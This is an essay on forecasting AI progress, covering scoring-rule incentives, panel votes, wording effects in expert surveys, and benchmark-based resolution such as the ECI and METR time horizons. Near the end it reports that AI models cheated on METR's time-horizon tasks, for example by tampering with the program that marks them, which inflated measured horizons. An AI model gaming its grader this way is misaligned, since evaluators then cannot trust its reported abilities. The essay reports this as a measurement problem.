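Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions and prizes for the top three. One forecaster knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed against 30 less accurate players. When she reported honestly, she won a prize 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, she gained much less from distorting one forecast.

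Competition also discourages experts from sharing their reasons. The organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize pool eventually required at least three comments from each participant. One of the platform's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, because he did better by not sharing.

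Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. Their remedy is to add chance by holding a lottery in which better forecasts have better odds. With *n* forecasters, each one wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average score of the others)

The score must be proper and lie between 0 and 1. One such score is 1 minus the quadratic penalty. The table shows the odds for three experts.

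| Report for rapid progress | Chance of the prize if progress is not rapid | Chance of the prize if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 20% | 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% | 49% |

An expert can't change the other scores in the formula, so her chance of winning is highest when she maximizes her own expected score, which she does by reporting her belief. But the incentive is weak. With three experts, reporting 5% instead of a true belief of 20% lowers her chance of winning by only 0.75 percentage points. With 339 experts, the drop is less than 0.01 points. No one's chance of winning can be more than twice the average, so even the best forecaster will usually lose.

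To give the best forecaster a better chance, the organisers can hold a separate lottery on each question and award the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions about AI rarely meet that condition, since a single breakthrough could affect most of them. For related questions, the organisers can pick one at random and hold a lottery on that one alone, which preserves honesty but makes the result depend more on luck.

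There is little evidence on how such lotteries work in practice. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, wrote in a forum comment that the company had tried rewards based on chance and that they "seemed somewhat helpful". Metaculus instead divides its prize money among many forecasters. Since March 2024, according to its *Scores FAQ*, each forecaster's share has depended on the square of her total score relative to the others. Squaring still favors gambles, because a certain score of 10 counts as 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 counts as 200 on average. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then matters less.

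Exaggeration may even make a panel's average forecast more accurate than honesty would. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which it does, presumably because exaggeration offsets the excessive weight that a plain average gives to information the experts share. But organisers with honest answers can make that correction themselves, while they can't easily recover honest answers from distorted ones.

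### When the platform rewards the wrong number

A platform can accidentally turn a proper score into an improper one. On Good Judgment Open, forecasters can update their answers while a question is open. The platform averages each forecaster's daily Brier scores, then multiplies the difference between that average and the crowd's by the percentage of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this kind of weighting makes the score improper when a question can close early.

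In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves to "no". A forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and zero after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the year. Leaving out the comparison with the crowd, which she can't affect, her expected penalty is

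0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is smallest at *p* = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, although she believes the chance is 10%. In a more extreme example, a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that she should report 99.86%, but the method from their first example gives 88%, which is still far above what she believes.

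The remedy is to give the first two weeks the same weight whether or not the event happens. Both terms then contain 2/52, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus does this by giving forecasters a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date.

This matters for AI because a question about reaching a milestone by 2030 can resolve to "yes" at any time but to "no" only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen give a real example of the flaw, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's initial probability was too high, as the flaw would encourage. They doubt that people overestimated deliberately, but forecasters can learn from a score without understanding its formula. One question is only weak evidence either way.

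It isn't clear whether Good Judgment Open has fixed the flaw. Its parent company told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during an earlier tournament for US intelligence agencies, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company also said that its separate platform for superforecasters uses a proper score. GJ Open's FAQ, last updated in August 2023, still describes the participation rate and mentions no correction for early closing. It defines the rate as a percentage of "possible days" but doesn't say whether days after an early closing count. Another platform that Sempere and Lawsen criticised, CSET-Foretell, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has since closed. RAND's archive of the platform still ranks forecasters by relative Brier score.

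Even a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting if one answer would be scored later than the other and the forecaster cares less about later scores. One of the best forecasters on CSET-Foretell wrote under a question about antitrust lawsuits that he would get a lot of points for a "yes", while a "no" could come only in five years, when he probably wouldn't care. Suppose an expert gives an AI milestone a 20% chance, a "yes" would be scored next year and a "no" in 2030, and she cares half as much about the later score. Under the quadratic rule, her best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. LEAP's question about the pace of progress avoids this problem because FRI will settle it in December 2030 whatever happens.

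### Influencing the published figure

Sometimes an expert cares more about the panel's figure than about her own score. Someone campaigning for AI regulation may want the panel to report a high probability of rapid progress, and so may an employee whose company is raising money. A researcher who thinks that talk of future AI distracts people from present harms may want a low one. But one expert who answers 90% instead of 20% raises the average of a 339-person panel by only 0.2 percentage points and hardly moves the median. Advocacy matters more if many experts want the same thing, or if it affects who takes part.

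If company employees exaggerated AI progress much more than everyone else, their forecasts should differ from those of other groups. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 20. This is good evidence against a large distortion confined to one profession.

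Smaller distortions could easily go unnoticed. If answers within each group typically vary by 15 percentage points around the group's average, the true gap between 76 industry experts and 68 economists would have to be about seven points for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The groups are also a crude guide to what people stand to gain. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for the five leading companies, and two policy specialists may be campaigning for opposite laws. Comparing groups also won't reveal exaggeration that they all share.

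A clear difference between the groups wouldn't prove dishonesty either. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join AI companies, and once there they may see unreleased models. Groups can also disagree without any obvious difference in motive. AI Impacts reports in the *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others.

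Advocacy might also have affected who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and half of those who did gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many were written from the point of view of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't take part only because she rarely answers such e-mails, but she suspected that the survey attracted people "keen to have their voices heard".

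The AI Impacts team tried to limit this problem with a vague invitation that mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. More importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These people are unlikely to be campaigners, so campaigners probably didn't produce the result. But if many respondents write 5% to mean "small but not zero", equal medians could hide real differences between groups. This comparison also doesn't test answers about the pace of progress.

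Small payments for accuracy are unlikely to deter a determined advocate. Suppose organisers pay each expert $100 minus $100 times her quadratic penalty. If she believes an event has a 20% chance but reports 50%, she earns on average only $9 less than if she had reported 20%. Karger and colleagues found that modest prizes improved accuracy, but their participants had no obvious stake in the answers. Paying people to take part may do more to limit advocacy, because it gives a reason to respond to those who have no cause to promote. AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 for this purpose.

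### Judging one's own forecast

In panel resolution, experts vote on the outcome they earlier tried to predict. Suppose 231 of LEAP's 339 experts vote in December 2030. One of them had predicted that 35% would choose "rapid", although she now thinks progress was moderate. If 70 of the other 230 choose "rapid", her honest vote leaves the share at 30.3%, and voting "rapid" raises it to 30.7%. However the others vote, she can move the share by only 0.43 points, so lying would barely improve her score. She also doesn't know how they will vote, so she can't be sure which vote would help her.

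A motive that many experts share is more dangerous. If 40 of them vote "rapid" when they would otherwise have chosen "moderate", the share voting "rapid" rises by 17 points. They don't have to conspire or care about the prize. Experts who have predicted rapid progress for years may want to believe it has arrived, while those who dismissed the predictions as hype may want to believe it hasn't. LEAP's scenarios are broad enough for both groups to interpret the evidence in their own favor.

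When a question is decided by majority vote, a single vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If each of the other 230 experts is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of an even split is about 5%. If each has only a 40% chance of voting yes, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. But a group of 20 experts who switch from no to yes can raise the yes vote from 47% to 55% and reverse the result. LEAP's newer question about AGI depends on such a majority.

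The result also depends on who remains to vote. FRI planned to run LEAP's monthly surveys for three years from 2025, so they should end at least two years before the vote. FRI will then have to bring the experts back for a special poll or recruit a replacement panel, as the question allows.

Experts may drop out for reasons related to how they would vote. Suppose 102 of the original 339 experts (30%) would choose "rapid". Many of them work in AI and are too busy to answer, so 44 drop out, along with 64 of the other 237. Of the 231 who remain, 25% would choose "rapid", even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who correctly predicted 30% for the original panel would be off by five points. Replacing each missing economist with another economist wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the economists who leave may hold different views from those who stay.

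If different experts made the forecasts and judged them, no expert could influence her own result. The simplest way to do this is to divide the panel at random and ask each half to predict the other half's vote. But each vote would then have about 115 voters instead of 231, which raises the typical random error in a share of about 30% from 3 percentage points to 4.3. Splitting the panel also does nothing about motives that both halves share.

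Outside judges have no forecasts of their own to defend, but they may have other interests. A panel recruited in 2030 might include many people who entered the field because of the progress they would be judging. FRI could poll both the original experts and a new panel in December 2030. If their votes differed, FRI would know that the result depended on whom it asked, but not which group was right.

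## How do the wording and range of the scenarios change the answers?

An expert who has no reason to misreport can still give a different answer when the organisers reword a question or change its options. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because she believes the number she writes down.

### Does LEAP's slow scenario start too high?

LEAP's 2025 question about the pace of progress described three versions of AI at the end of 2030, and the argument over it began with the slowest. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard complained that the options left out a world in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031, or improves only a little, and wanted that to be the slow scenario. Three ambitious descriptions might anchor experts, pulling their answers toward the descriptions even when they disagree with them. In a later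 comment, Bouchard guessed that AI had well under a 0.1% chance of gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030. An expert who agreed would have to choose "slow" even though she expects a world nothing like the one it describes.

Murphy replied that the words "best matching" cover this case, because the slow scenario is the closest option to stagnation. He added that extra scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover the extremes. He also said some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

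Even if an expert understands that stagnation counts as slow, she may give it less thought than the three scenarios she has just spent several pages reading about. Bouchard's evidence that the slow scenario is too demanding isn't conclusive. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, while the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers by 2030. But the scenario's robots work slowly, in some modern homes, with occasional human help, which is a much lower standard.

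Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI, defended the question by noting that the experts' average for slow was only 28%, so most of them apparently didn't find the scenario wildly unrealistic as a minimum. He also argued that a large anchoring effect should have made these answers inconsistent with those to LEAP's other questions, several of which let people predict very little progress. Bouchard answered that if 95% had gone to slow, someone could have cited that too, as proof that respondents had seen through the framing. The 28% average isn't evidence against a bias if any other result would also have been counted against it.

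Bouchard is right that the 28% alone can't settle the matter. Tereick's comparison is a better test, but it needs a second question that measures the same thing. LEAP's other questions covered different subjects, such as jobs, mathematics and AI's effect on society by 2040, and an expert could expect rapid technical progress and slow social change without contradiction.

### An equal share for every option

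The number of options may itself affect experts' answers. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen published five studies of this effect, which they called partition dependence. When people divide 100% among a list of possible events, they seem to start with an equal share for each (33% with three options, 25% with four) and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

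A simplified formula shows what this could do to a scenario question. If *d* is the weight that an expert unintentionally puts on the equal share, her answer is

(1 − *d*) × her belief + *d* × the equal share

Suppose three experts each give a 25% chance to slow progress, 55% to moderate progress and 20% to rapid progress. Their answers drift from their beliefs by different amounts, so they hold different beliefs despite giving the same answers. The organisers then add "stagnation" as a fourth option.

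| Weight on the equal share | Actual belief in rapid | Answer for rapid, three options | Answer for rapid, four options | Answer for slow, three options | Slow and stagnation together, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 1/4 | 16% | 20% | 18% | 25% | 29% |
| 1/2 | 7% | 20% | 16% | 25% | 33% |

With three options, the experts give the same answers, even though one of them thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as another does. No analysis of those answers can reveal the disagreement, because the experts' answers differ only when they see a different list of options.

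### A test with two versions of the form

FRI could detect this drift by randomly giving half of a panel the three scenarios and the other half a version that adds stagnation. The new option only splits off some of the worlds that previously counted as slow. If the list itself has no effect, the averages for rapid and moderate should be the same in both halves, and the average for slow in the first half should equal the sum of the averages for slow and stagnation in the second.

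With a panel of LEAP's size, the choice of which answers to compare strongly affects whether the test can detect an effect. With 115 experts in each half, and answers that typically vary by 15 percentage points, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.5 points. An expert who puts half her weight on the equal share changes her answer for rapid by only four points, which the test would probably miss. But her total for the bottom of the range rises by eight points, because it now covers two of the four options instead of one of three. A test that compares these totals would usually detect any average weight above a third.

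A higher total for slow and stagnation could mean that experts drift toward equal shares, or that the new option reminded them of a possibility they had neglected. A third version could distinguish these explanations by splitting moderate progress into two options, without changing the range or introducing a new kind of world. If the total for moderate then rises, the number of options is affecting the answers. Bouchard's own proposal, three options with a lower slow scenario, would test the effect of changing the range while keeping the number of options the same. The average for rapid should stay the same there too, because the organisers haven't changed that end of the range.

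A clear difference would help readers judge how far to trust the exact figure, but it wouldn't show which version brings out what experts believe, because answers to any list can drift toward an equal share for each scenario. Murphy said that FRI was including tests of framing in LEAP and would publish more about them.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the list of options by asking its panel when they expected a "rapid AI progress" scenario. But wording also affects answers to questions about dates, and researchers have tested this effect with far more people.

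### Tasks or occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results of AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions. One group estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while another estimated when machines could do this for every *occupation*. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an inherent advantage.

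In the combined forecast, the chance that machines could do every task reached 50% in 2047, but the chance that they could do every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. The dates should be closer, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

These dates come from curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. The gap is just as obvious in the raw answers, which AI Impacts published in 2024.

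| Median answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The table also shows a second effect of wording. Half of the respondents gave a number of years for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each number of years. Both groups had read the same definition. For tasks, the first group gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. The second group gave a median probability of only 30% for 20 years, and its median didn't reach 50% until the question about 40 years.

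The questions behind the 69-year gap differed by more than one word, although critics often attribute the gap to a single word change. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed several about specific jobs, and having just thought about replacing a surgeon may make people more cautious about replacing all workers.

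The assumption about science probably explains only part of the gap. The forecast for tasks reached 80% in 2110. For disruption alone to reduce that to 50% around 2116, respondents would have to think there was an almost 40% chance that a catastrophe or other upheaval would stop the automation of work (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A real difference in meaning between tasks and occupations may explain some of the rest. Murphy thinks people can reasonably dispute that the two are equivalent. A job might, for example, also involve deciding which tasks to do and taking responsibility for them. But this difference can hardly explain a gap of decades when the definition already covers *every* task.

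The gap remained in the next edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the 1,580 respondents in the analysis gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap had shrunk from 69 years to 56, mostly because the date for occupations became 18 years earlier. The researchers said they still didn't know why the gap was so large, although the definitions and the way they asked probably contributed.

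The forecast for tasks moved by five years in a little over a year, but asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 56 years. A survey that repeats the same wording can therefore give good evidence that opinion is changing, even though the date itself remains doubtful. Readers usually see only one of the dates. AI Impacts looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the forecast for tasks, and one also gave the later forecast for occupations.

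Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023 AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. One version limited the period to 100 years, another specified that people would be unable to control the AI, and the third did neither. AI Impacts reports that every version had a median of 5% or 10%.

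### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Extinction forecasts were far less stable when FRI changed how people expressed them. In its 2023 study, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after reading examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

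People who have no precise figure in mind will look for hints about what kind of number the organisers expect, and both versions of the question gave one. The blank percentage box suggested a whole number between 0 and 100, while the list of rare events suggested that the answer could be a very small probability. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Two more groups could have shown this, one given percentages with the examples and the other given odds without them.

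AI Impacts gives several reasons not to discount its own 5% because of this result. To its knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced machines also had more time to compare the risk with other rare events. Yet their figures were similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who hadn't. Even if the effect were widespread, the lower figures wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

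The effect is probably much smaller for questions about the pace of progress. Murphy distinguished measuring very low probabilities from the wider problem of question wording, and most experts don't consider rapid progress a one-in-a-million event. An expert who thinks the chance is 20% can easily write "1 in 5". The risk is greater for someone like Bouchard, who thinks even the slow scenario is very unlikely. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters to such a person but hardly shows on a form that asks for percentages.

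### The same scenarios in two surveys

The 2026 study of AI's economic effects by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also used LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The median expert in that study gave rapid progress a 10% chance, while the median in LEAP's February 2026 wave was 20%. The table shows each group's median, with the middle half of its answers in brackets.

| Group | Rapid, economic study | Rapid, LEAP | Slow, economic study | Slow, LEAP |
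|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts (121 and 231) | 10% (5–20) | 20% (10–30) | 30% (18–60) | 24% (12–31) |
| Economists (69 and 54) | 10% (7–20) | 20% (10–30) | 40% (17–60) | 25% (15–40) |
| Superforecasters (38 and 55) | 10% (5–15) | 15% (10–28) | 41% (30–66) | 26% (15–34) |
| General public (401 and 706) | 19% (5–25) | 20% (15–29) | 30% (20–60) | 28% (20–35) |

Comparing the economic study with LEAP's original 2025 question may not be a clean test of wording, although the wording did differ. The economic study used a majority question, in which respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option". For LEAP's original question, respondents estimated the percentage of panellists who would choose each scenario.

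A single belief can produce both medians. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 65% of a panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. "Rapid" would then win a majority only if progress is rapid, so she would put the chance of that majority at 10%. But the share of the panel she expects to vote "rapid" is 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15%, or 20%.

The spread of the answers fits this explanation. In the economic study, a quarter of each group gave slow progress about 60% or more. In LEAP, the top quarter of answers started at only 31% for all experts and 40% for economists. People who are confident about which scenario will win can answer the majority question with a number near 0% or 100% and still expect the other scenarios to get some votes.

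However, this explanation depends on what LEAP asked in February. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues describe that wave as an abridged version of their own survey. If it kept the majority question, the two surveys did not differ in this wording. LEAP's experts might then have repeated their earlier answers, since their median and middle half for rapid progress were the same as in the first wave.

The two surveys also recruited different people. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic study and 23% of those in LEAP. That can't explain the whole gap, because the economists alone differed by 10 points. But the economists were also selected differently. LEAP chose people who work on AI, while the economic study also invited specialists in growth and well-known economists from any field. The two samples' median forecasts for US economic growth in 2030, a measurable outcome, were close,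 at 2.5% in the economic study and 2.7% in LEAP. This makes a large difference in outlook less likely, though people who agree about growth can still disagree about AI.

Timing is another possible cause. The economic study collected answers from early October 2025 to the end of February 2026, and LEAP collected them from 9 February to 2 March. Some people in the economic study therefore answered four months before anyone in LEAP, without knowing what AI companies would release in between.

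The economic study's form also included a number that could have acted as an anchor. Just below the scenarios, respondents read that the average expert in an earlier LEAP survey had expected 22.3% of panellists to choose "rapid". If this pulled their answers upward, the median of 10% would have been lower without it. But it might also have lowered some answers, since a scenario chosen by only 22% of panellists is unlikely to be the most popular choice. The surveys differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the 10-point gap comes from any one difference. Randomly assigning both wordings within one panel, in the same weeks, would give a much clearer answer.

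### Faults in the scenarios

Part of the problem is that the rapid scenario bundles many capabilities together, which leaves respondents to decide how many of them have to arrive. It includes an AI agent that writes a prize-winning novel, turns it into a film, negotiates the contracts and runs the marketing, and also a household robot that repairs the plumbing. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* quotes the corrected sentence in the institute's report, which refers to a rapid scenario "that matches some of these claims" without specifying how many.

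The economic study divides the scenarios into five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose an expert gives each area a 40% chance of reaching the rapid level, independently of the others. The chance that all five reach it is about 1%, and the chance that at least three do is about 32%. Progress in one area would probably help the others, which would bring the two figures closer together. Another question in the study states how many abilities are needed, describing a single household robot that can do at least four of five named chores in more than 99% of attempts.

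The scenarios also mix capability with adoption. Experts are instructed to consider only what AI can do, but the scenarios also describe what people do with it. In the slow scenario, "writers enjoy a small productivity boost" and nearly all breakthroughs come from human-run labs. In the moderate one, people still run the boardrooms. An expert might expect AI to be capable of running a company by 2030 while shareholders and regulators refuse to let it. Under the instructions she should ignore the refusal, but the world she expects looks more like the moderate scenario. The same confusion may have led some experts in the AI Impacts survey to forecast later dates, since "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and unions more readily than "task" does.

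Experts also disagree about how capable AI already is. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. In it, 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but a disagreement of this size would affect any scenario that describes a level of ability instead of a change from today. A panellist who thinks AI has already reached the slow scenario would take "slow" to mean almost no progress in five years, while Bouchard takes it to mean something close to AGI. Both could give the scenario a 28% probability, and averaging their answers would combine two unrelated forecasts.

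Murphy said that FRI had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that such additions make a survey more tiring and can introduce new errors. The economic study included a short quiz about current AI, with questions such as how long a software task AI could complete in more than half of its attempts. A quiz can identify people who haven't kept up with the field, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two experts who know the same facts and judge them differently.

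The scenarios leave gaps between them. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs, while in the moderate one it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. If AI in 2030 can do nine in ten of the eight-hour jobs but only a third of the five-day ones, it will be clearly between the two. Panellists have to choose the "best matching" scenario, but the form has no scale for measuring which one is nearer.

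## Can the pace of AI progress be tied to measurements?

A published index could provide the scale that LEAP's descriptions lack. Organisers would define slow, moderate and rapid progress by how far the index rises, then check its value in 2030 instead of holding a vote.

### A question built on an index

One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd counts 37 of them. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old scores.

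Epoch gets around this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

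On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a score of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024 and rose at roughly half that rate before. Suppose, then, that slow progress means less than 8 points a year, which would be a return to the older rate, moderate means 8 to 20, and rapid means more than 20. These cut-offs are only illustrative. The full question might read:

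> How fast will AI capabilities rise between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2030? Give each answer a probability, so that the three add up to 100%. Slow means less than 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), moderate means 8 to 20, and rapid means more than 20. For each date, the organisers will take the highest ECI score of any model that the public or paying customers could use by then. They will divide the rise between the two scores by four, without rounding. Both scores will come from the last edition of the data that Epoch AI publishes on or before 31 March 2031. The organisers will archive that edition, and later corrections will not change the result. If Epoch AI has changed the scale, the organisers will convert the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. If Epoch AI stops updating the index before 31 December 2030, they will use the last edition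 and divide the rise since 31 December 2026 by the number of years up to the last update. If that update came before 31 December 2028, they will cancel the question and score nobody.

Both scores have to come from the same edition because Epoch estimates all scores together, so adding a new test can change the scores of old models.

Measuring over four years limits the effect of a single release on the measured pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. At 15 points a year, eight months of progress is 10 points. If a similar model came out just before the deadline instead of just after, it would add 10 points a year to a one-year measurement, which could change the result from moderate to rapid progress. It would add only 2.5 points a year to a four-year measurement.

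An expert can answer this question with her own probabilities instead of predicting a vote, and the organisers can still score those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. The organisers can also publish each year how much the measurement has risen so far.

The cancellation clause can still distort her answer. An index is most likely to break down when models improve so fast that they ace every test in it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects the organisers to cancel the question half the time if progress is rapid and 10% of the time if it isn't. Her answer counts only if the question survives, and in that case the chance of rapid progress is

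(0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10/0.82 = 12%

So she should report 12%, and a reader who overlooks the clause will think she is more sceptical than she is. This is why the fallback is to continue the question with an older edition where possible. Organisers could also ask separately for the probability that they will have to cancel the question.

### A forecast that events nearly overtook

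LEAP has already asked about a measurement of this kind, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve falls to 80%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this puts very different tests on one scale, from tasks that take a person a second to tasks that take a full working day.

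A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, it would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, and the model may finish much sooner.

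In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast progress on this benchmark. They expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a model reached 3.1 hours.

That left a gap of about 10% for the rest of the year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the 50% horizon of recent models doubles about every three and a half months. At a similar rate, the 80% horizon would close the gap in about two weeks. Even at the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December. The trend could stop, and some experts had answered before the new reading came out. But anyone could see within days, without waiting for a vote, that the forecast was probably too low.

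The example also shows why the resolution text must specify which models count. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models at about 1.5 hours in a report covering mid-February to mid-March 2026, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. It judged that the companies' best internal models were probably at 3 to 4 hours. A company may therefore have had a model at the level experts forecast for December before the survey began.

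### When the measurement needs a judge

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing mark without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that marks it. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which amounts to about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every three and a half months.

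A question with a cut-off at 40 hours could have resolved either way. The organisers can decide in advance that cheating counts as failure, but someone still has to read the runs and decide in which ones the model cheated. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs METR had originally scored as successes. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and now lists about 12, so the answer to a question with a cut-off at 13 hours would have changed.

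By November the time horizon looked even less secure as a measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on public models, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Its appendices include diagnostics for the time horizon and the method for another measure, MCI. A question about the time horizon in 2030 would need a fallback at least as careful as the one for the ECI.

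Benchmarks are least reliable when models answer nearly every question correctly. In the formula above, ability depends on the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Going from 50% to 51% correct on a set of equally difficult questions raises a model's estimated ability by 0.04 (if *a* is 1), while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, almost 18 times as much. A wrong answer key for one question in a hundred therefore hardly changes the estimate for a mediocre model, but it could greatly change the estimate for the best model, on which the pace question entirely depends. Adding harder tests can make an index reliable again, provided someone writes them in time.

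Even an accurate index may not measure what people mean by rapid progress. Epoch AI tested four series for acceleration and found it in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. The fourth series, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it could have missed a change. But organisers who had picked that series might have concluded that the pace was steady.

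In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the stronger claim that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. A company's own tasks may not represent work elsewhere, but they are closer to what most people care about than a test with an answer key.

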